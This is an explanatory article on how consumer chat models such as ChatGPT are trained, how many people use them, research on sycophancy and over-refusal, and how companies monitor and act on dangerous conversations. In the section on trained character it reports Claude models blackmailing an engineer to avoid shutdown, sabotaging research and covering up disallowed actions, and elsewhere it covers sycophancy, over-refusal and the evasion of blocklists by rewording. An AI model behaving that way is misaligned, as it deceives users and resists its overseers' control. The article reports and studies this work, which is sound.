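# Consumer chat models at mass scale: how misuse and safety failures are monitored, and how the public and governments respond

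## How chat models are made and how they reached a billion people

A chat model is a language model that a company has trained further to hold a conversation and follow a user's requests. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok. People use these systems to draft emails, study, look things up and talk about their private lives. Some users also try to get help with harming others, and sometimes the model's own answers cause harm. Nobody can read billions of messages a day, so companies use software to search them. Researchers, courts and regulators rely on what the companies publish and on their own investigations.

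### From text predictor to chat model

A language model takes a string of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers begin by pre-training the model, which means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at this stage as purely a predictor of the next word, with fairly narrow uses.

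A model trained to predict text may not answer the person using it. When OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of this kind, was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. That is a plausible continuation of such a sentence on a web page, but useless to someone who wanted a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes this example and introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples and rewards. ChatGPT followed some months later, and the InstructGPT paper is still the clearest account of the basic training stages.

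After pre-training, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers. It hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted harmful outputs on a screening test, and had them write good answers to prompts. The fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others by customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

Writing model answers is slow, and comparing answers is faster. So in the second stage the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Four ranked answers give six pairs; nine give 36. From these pairs OpenAI trained a preference model (the paper's own term is "reward model"), which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

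P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead means about 73%, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, with no human involved, and the preference model scored each one. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then changed the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer became more likely. Left alone, this process can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly, because the score is only an estimate of what people like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point, the version fine-tuned on the contractors' example answers:

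reward = r − β · log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this stage)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-word training because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

The additional training worked by the measure OpenAI had chosen. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

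The contractors whose preferences trained the model were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's written instructions and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to one particular group of people, and they did not claim it was the right group. The raters' habits also showed up in the model's answers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the preference model had learned to do the same. Training on raters' preferences can also teach sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

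Companies have made many additions to this process since 2022, including written rulebooks. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own draft against a list of principles and rewrites it, and developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model also does some of the comparing in place of people, using the principles to pick the less harmful of two answers, and those picks train the preference model. Much of the training data is therefore AI-generated, and people influence the result mainly by writing the principles. OpenAI published its own rulebook, the Model Spec, in May 2024, partly as guidance for the people who produce its comparison data.

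Chatterji and colleagues list two other ways to shape a model's behavior. Developers can reward the model directly for correct answers to questions whose answers are known, without using a preference model. They can also change its behavior without retraining by using a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the company sends along with every user's message. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times and occasionally adjusts the weights and the system prompt between replacements, so a finding about ChatGPT applies to the version that was running at the time.

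### Counting the users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a "research preview", and more than a million people had registered by December 5. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, used the company's own logs and give the best record up to mid-2025. Later figures come from announcements. OpenAI's page for its 2025 developer day (OpenAI, 2025) gives one, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported another in February. The September figure comes from the Chinese portal Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), and the December figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The one outside estimate is from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* (2026).

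| Date | Users | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 100 million | weekly, logged in | Chatterji and colleagues |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million | weekly | Chatterji and colleagues |
| July 2025 | over 700 million | weekly, including people not logged in | Chatterji and colleagues |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | weekly | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | about 900 million | weekly | eWeek |
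| May 2026 | about 1 billion | monthly, app only (outside estimate) | eWeek |
| September 2026 | over 1.2 billion | weekly | Sina |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying | weekly | DoNews |

The May figure can't be compared directly with the others. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once in the month, so for the same product it can never be lower than the weekly count and is usually well above it. Sensor Tower's estimate also leaves out people who use ChatGPT in a web browser, whom OpenAI's weekly figure includes. The first difference raises Sensor Tower's number relative to OpenAI's and the second lowers it, both by unknown amounts, so nobody can convert one number into the other. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that "our models" reached more than one billion active users, without giving a period or naming ChatGPT. In *A milestone in expanding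 access to AI*, it has since claimed more than one billion weekly users of ChatGPT.

None of these figures is strictly a count of people. Chatterji and colleagues note in a footnote that OpenAI counts logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts counts twice, as does someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in. The issue came up again in December 2026, when Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reported a dispute on social media over the 1.2 billion figure. The site found no proof of deliberate manipulation and no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people. A billion is probably the right order of magnitude, but the second digit of 1.2 billion deserves little weight.

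Since July 2023, ChatGPT use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Many of these places started with few users, so they do not necessarily have the most users now. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. By contrast, over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English.

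The gender balance of users has also shifted. In the first months, about 80% of active users with recognisably gendered first names had typically masculine ones, according to Chatterji and colleagues. By June 2025 that share was 48%, and OpenAI reported a year later that people with typically feminine names accounted for most usage. Among adults who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of messages. Both analyses exclude anyone who reported being under 18, so neither measures how many children use the product.

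ChatGPT's rivals are growing faster from much smaller bases. Sensor Tower put the yearly growth in monthly app users at 62% for ChatGPT, 640% for Claude and 973% for Meta AI, as eWeek reported.

### Misuse, safety failure and how to measure them

Misuse is a user's attempt to get a chat model to help with something harmful or forbidden. A safety failure is harmful or rule-breaking behaviour by the model itself, whatever the user intended. When researchers instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it complied, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. A user who sent that instruction to harass someone would be misusing the model. InstructGPT also invented facts while summarising a document for someone who wanted an accurate summary, which was a safety failure.

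A single conversation can contain both misuse and a safety failure. A user who asks for help with a crime is misusing the model even if it refuses, and if it helps, there is also a safety failure. The two need different remedies. A company can ban an account for misuse, but that doesn't fix a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked in good faith.

Companies use classifiers to find either one in a mass of text. A classifier is a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories, such as "threat of violence" and "harmless". Many are now language models with written instructions. Chatterji and colleagues used one to sort about a million ChatGPT messages by whether they concerned work, without any researcher reading them. The classifier also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "10 more" makes sense only after an earlier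 one, such as a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The team compared the classifier's decisions with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. This check is sensible, but people who agree to publish their chats may write differently from people who expect privacy.

An AI judge is a language model that reads a conversation and rates it against written rules, for instance on how much a reply encourages self-harm. Judges and classifiers overlap, since a judge's rating can serve as a category. A judge generally makes a more open-ended assessment than a classifier, and its errors can be harder to spot because they resemble reasonable opinions.

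Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs, and the choice among those three matters a great deal. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. At the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about 50 million a day. The percentage doesn't show how many people sent them, because a few heavy users or many occasional ones could produce the same share.

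Precision and recall also measure how good a detector is. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Suppose a company scans a million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a genuine threat of violence. Its classifier catches 900 of them, so recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are real, so precision is about 8%. Almost any detector has low precision when the events it looks for are rare, which is a large part of why companies need people to review what the software flags.

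The same arithmetic shows that the true number of cases equals the number of flagged conversations × precision ÷ recall, so a count of flags alone is not enough to calculate it. Recall is the hardest of the three figures to measure because it requires looking for cases the detector missed.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how chat models behave and how people respond to them, and each suits a different question:

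- Controlled experiments: does a particular kind of training cause a particular behaviour?
- Company procedures: what does a company say it does when its software flags a conversation, and who decides?
- Studies of conversation logs: how often does something happen in real use?
- Replay studies, in which developers run past conversations through a new model: how is that model likely to behave once people start using it?
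- Enforcement counts and threat reports: how many accounts did a company ban or report, and for what?
- Outside tests with simulated users: how does a released model respond when a researcher poses as, say, a teenager in crisis?
- Incidents and lawsuits: what has gone wrong at least once, and in what sequence?
- Surveys: what do people expect of these companies, and what do they fear?
- Laws and official records: what must companies do, and what have governments done when they fell short?

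## Experiments on how training for conversation changes a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more common, whatever the reason for the rating. If a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a paragraph about it, one answer might go along with the claim and another might politely correct it. A rater who knows the facts will probably choose the correction. Other raters won't know or won't check, and agreement is pleasant to read, so the agreeable answer may win slightly more than half of the comparisons.

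### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Some invented numbers show what training can make of such a small lead. Say raters choose the agreeable answer (A) over the accurate one (B) 55% of the time. Turning round the preference model's formula from the previous section gives the gap between the two scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Before reinforcement learning, the model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time. Training shifts probability towards the better-scoring answer, and the penalty for moving away from the starting point grows as it does so. The shift stops where both answers earn the same reward after the penalty. Setting those two rewards equal gives

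odds of A after training = odds of A before × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

where the odds of A are its probability divided by B's, and β is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Nobody in this example wanted a model that agrees 93% of the time, and raters chose the agreeable answer in only 55% of comparisons. The preference model learned that slight preference correctly, and optimisation then amplified it. If raters had instead chosen the accurate answer 55% of the time, optimisation with the weakest penalty in the table would have cut agreeable answers from 20% to under 1%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons into a biased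 reward and then amplifies the behaviour. According to the paper, earlier work often left it unclear whether the reward, the optimisation algorithm or both together caused the increase.

### What raters prefer, and when sycophancy appears

The mechanism works only if raters tend to favour agreement. For evidence of this, most later papers cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). The team took comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, described each pair of answers by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as accurate as a preference model with 52 billion weights. With the other 22 features held constant, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, though this is a correlation in existing data.

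Newer measurements suggest that raters' preference for validating answers is smaller and less consistent than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. In those cases, raters who preferred agreement to a needless quibble were not rewarding flattery. The remaining pressure towards sycophancy depends on the subject, how open the user is to correction and the instructions raters receive.

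Preference training may also get more blame than it deserves. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often the model gave up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. Another measured how often it sided with a user's stated opinion. The third measured how far it protected the user's self-image when responding to requests for personal advice, including posts from a forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

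| Test | Model | Pre-trained only (%) | After example answers (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
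| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came after that stage, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, when OLMo 3's score on opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Fine-tuning on example answers made all three models better at holding on to a correct answer but much more flattering in personal advice, a difference that a single sycophancy score would have hidden.

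Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were collections of example answers. The team describes this evidence as suggestive, since a dataset can activate the pattern without being its source.

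The result provides only a limited defence of preference training. These models have 3 to 8 billion weights, and their preference training used a fixed set of comparisons, whereas ChatGPT's training scores new answers as the model writes them. Developers also often take example answers from existing chat models. If preference training made those older models sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy from the examples, and the table would show it as an effect of the earlier stage. The study is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without preference training of its own, but it does not show how much a strong reward for user approval can add.

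### Training a model to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports an experiment showing that a change of tone can be enough to cause both effects. The paper was first posted in July 2025, and *Nature* published it the following April. The researchers took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, containing 3,667 of the model's replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The fine-tuning did not use raters' preferences.

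Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions, all with answers that a grader could check. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about 60% relative to where each task started. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

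The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user deferred to the model. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one sympathises and agrees that it is flat.

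Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks:

- They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining alone does not explain the damage.
- On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on one of them.
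- Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 6.99 points.
- Asking for warmth in a system prompt, with no retraining, also tended to raise errors, though less and less consistently.

Because the researchers changed the training and compared each model with its original version, the finding is causal for these five models and this training method. It is less certain which part of the method caused the effect. GPT-4o may have added some extra agreement to the replies it rewrote, and the team compared only 50 of them with the originals. The warm and cold replies may also differ in ways other than warmth. Companies' training is more elaborate and may reward accuracy at the same time. Sad users who hold false beliefs and ask factual questions may also be rare, although among hundreds of millions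 of users even a rare combination comes up often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, said the company had tried to improve the model's default personality and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

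OpenAI usually builds such an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes to the use of user feedback, memory (which carries information between conversations) and the recency of the training data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

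Adding a new reward signal can cancel the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one stays in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal favours an honest answer by 0.3 points and the thumbs signal favours an agreeable answer by 0.9. If thumbs carry a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 points. If they carry three tenths, the agreeable answer leads by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.06 points, and optimisation then enlarges that lead as before. OpenAI gave no figures for the real weights.

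OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, with some attention to high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's own expert testers also talked to it, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They complained mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

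The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease, and it chose the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test probably measured approval correctly, since users may well have liked the model. But it used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same things that the new reward had pushed up, so it could not show that the model had become too good at winning approval.

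The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

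The episode shows that a model can pass a large company's checks and still be badly sycophantic, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment in which the company removed the thumbs signal, or any other change, and retrained the model. The thumbs explanation is therefore the company's best judgement, although it fits the mechanism well and OpenAI has data that outsiders lack.

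### What these models do to the people who use them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested both whether people like sycophantic answers and whether they benefit from them, in two experiments with about 1,600 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing and read an AI's response. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version.

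People who got the sycophantic version were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Because participants were randomly assigned, these effects are causal, at least for what people said they would do. The researchers did not track what participants did afterwards. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This might explain the effect on participants, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not vary these mentions separately.

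The version that gave worse advice got better ratings, so a company that trained its model on those ratings would push it towards giving worse advice. Anthropic's study of real Claude conversations found a related pattern in users' approval ratings.

Harm from longer use is harder to establish. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

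The randomised comparisons gave modest and mixed results. Talking about personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation, but tended to lower emotional dependence. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether using it for four weeks is better or worse than not using it. The trial did not compare a sycophantic model with an honest one.

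### From outright refusal to partial answers

Training can also make a model too unwilling to help. Developers long taught chat models to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse the rest. With only these two responses, reducing over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) usually increases over-compliance (giving help the model should have withheld), and vice versa.

Suppose 1,000 people ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, and 990 of them want to avoid an accident. Refusing to answer would fail those 990, but a full answer, with quantities and tips for a stronger effect, would also help the other ten. Without having to guess who is asking, a model could instead name the products to keep apart, explain what to do after breathing the fumes and leave out the quantities.

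OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which are answers that help as far as its safety policies allow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training. The model first learns from examples that reason through those policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing to a safer alternative. Because the reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, a careful partial answer can earn more than a refusal or full instructions. For example, if a refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, it earns 0.1. Full instructions with those scores reversed also earn 0.1, while a partial answer that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness earns 0.63.

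OpenAI tested the training method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with the older o3. Each time, it found that the model handled requests with both harmless and harmful uses more safely, its remaining failures were less severe, and its answers were much more helpful. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

The method reduces both errors but does not eliminate either. A malicious user who would previously have got nothing now gets a partial answer, and several partial answers may together give more information than any one of them. Users with a good reason to want the details, such as chemistry teachers, also get an incomplete answer, which is a milder form of over-refusal. The method also depends on how well the grader judges severity, because the model learns to include dangerous details if the grader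 underrates their danger and to be vague if the grader overrates it.

Some researchers want to keep refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model while it writes, so that it refuses the same requests as before but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. This makes refusals more useful, but users whose harmless requests are wrongly refused still don't get an answer to them.

### Whether trained character carries over to new situations

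Developers cannot train a model on every conversation it will have, so they count on good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations. The best-documented test of this began with a failure in the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless almost entirely on ordinary chats. In fictional dilemmas where the models could act for themselves, for example by sending emails, they sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the chat training had been good enough for chat but had not carried over to models using tools.

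The team then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
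| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model to copy good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. Training on advice chats matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though in these chats the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks. It also gave the best overall score on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should think and act), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

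Training a model on something like a safety test can also make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, written to resemble ordinary text. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had been trained on synthetic documents about different rulebooks. These controlled experiments show the effect of the added training, but they cover only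 one company's models and a limited set of tests. The team says it cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI has had less success with training of this kind. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chats and tasks, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and no published experiment shows which of these differences explains the different results. Character training can carry over to new situations under some conditions, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

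The prospects are better for failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Sycophancy has several public tests, and OpenAI could have used one before releasing the April 2025 update.

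Anthropic's experience with its released models has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's judgement about its own company's models, and it gives no rate, but the team has access to the models' training and was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team now puts more effort into monitoring models in use and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause.

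## How companies detect, review and act on dangerous conversations

Tests before release can miss failures in training, so companies also monitor the conversations people have with released models. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how a case moves from the first automated warning to a call to the police. The post deals mainly with violence against other people. It gives no error rates, response times or staff numbers, so outsiders can judge the design of the process but not how well it works.

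### One conversation, from flag to police

A user might complain on Monday about a former manager, ask on Wednesday when a particular office closes, and ask on Friday how to get through a locked door without setting off the alarm. Any one of these messages could come from thousands of harmless people, but all three from the same user are worrying.

ChatGPT itself responds first. OpenAI trains it to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence, but to still discuss violence in history, news or fiction, leaving out operational detail where necessary. The company says it has also made the model better at detecting warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. A question asked on Friday might therefore get a guarded answer because of a complaint the user made on Monday, but that answer alone does not alert anyone at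 OpenAI.

Separate software does that. It analyses both what users write and how they behave, and OpenAI names three tools besides classifiers:

- Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before answering, can compare a longer exchange with a written rule.
- Hash matching turns a file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, and looks for it in a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. It is fast, but it can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, and it is no use against newly written text.
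- Blocklists contain forbidden items, such as particular phrases or web addresses. Users can often get round them by rewording.

A reasoning model can serve as a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-written safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that other companies can download. A developer puts a policy in the model's prompt, and the model classifies messages according to it. The developer can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model. ChatGPT's own detectors may be built differently.

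After the software flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it and the surrounding exchange, and considers any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It uses human reviewers because software can detect signs of danger without identifying what the user meant. The Friday message might come from a locksmith, a novelist or an employee who has left their keys inside.

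The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it a low priority, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer examination. If the offence deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut the user off immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision. Most cases end at this stage.

A ban stops the user from getting more help from ChatGPT, but it doesn't stop them from carrying out a plan they already have. OpenAI therefore investigates cases that show signs of serious real-world harm in more depth, and assesses the risk against structured criteria that it has not published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. When the company sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. This is a police referral, which a company makes on its own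 initiative rather than in response to a demand for data from a court or an investigator.

OpenAI says its criteria for referring users to police are flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention all of the target, the means and the timing in a chat. A rule that required all three would miss a user who mentioned a place and possibly a time, but no weapon and no intention to hurt anyone. A much looser rule would send police to the homes of people who were only angry, and a police visit, unlike the loss of an account, can't be reversed on appeal. Where to set the threshold became a public issue after the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

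### Other dangers take other routes

The test of imminent harm to others does not cover people at risk of harming themselves. For them, OpenAI relies mainly on ChatGPT's replies. It gives local crisis contacts, encourages the person to turn to a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI has acknowledged that the model's safety performance can degrade in long conversations, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

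Companies report child sexual abuse material through a separate channel. US law requires them to report the material they find, and they don't have to show that further harm is imminent. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews them and passes them to the police. A report can include the material itself and information about the user and the child.

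OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team handles organised misuse, such as scams, cyberattacks and covert political influence campaigns. Gizmodo noted that a single request from a propaganda operation may look like ordinary marketing, so investigators look for patterns in how a group behaves over time. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Khaleej Times.

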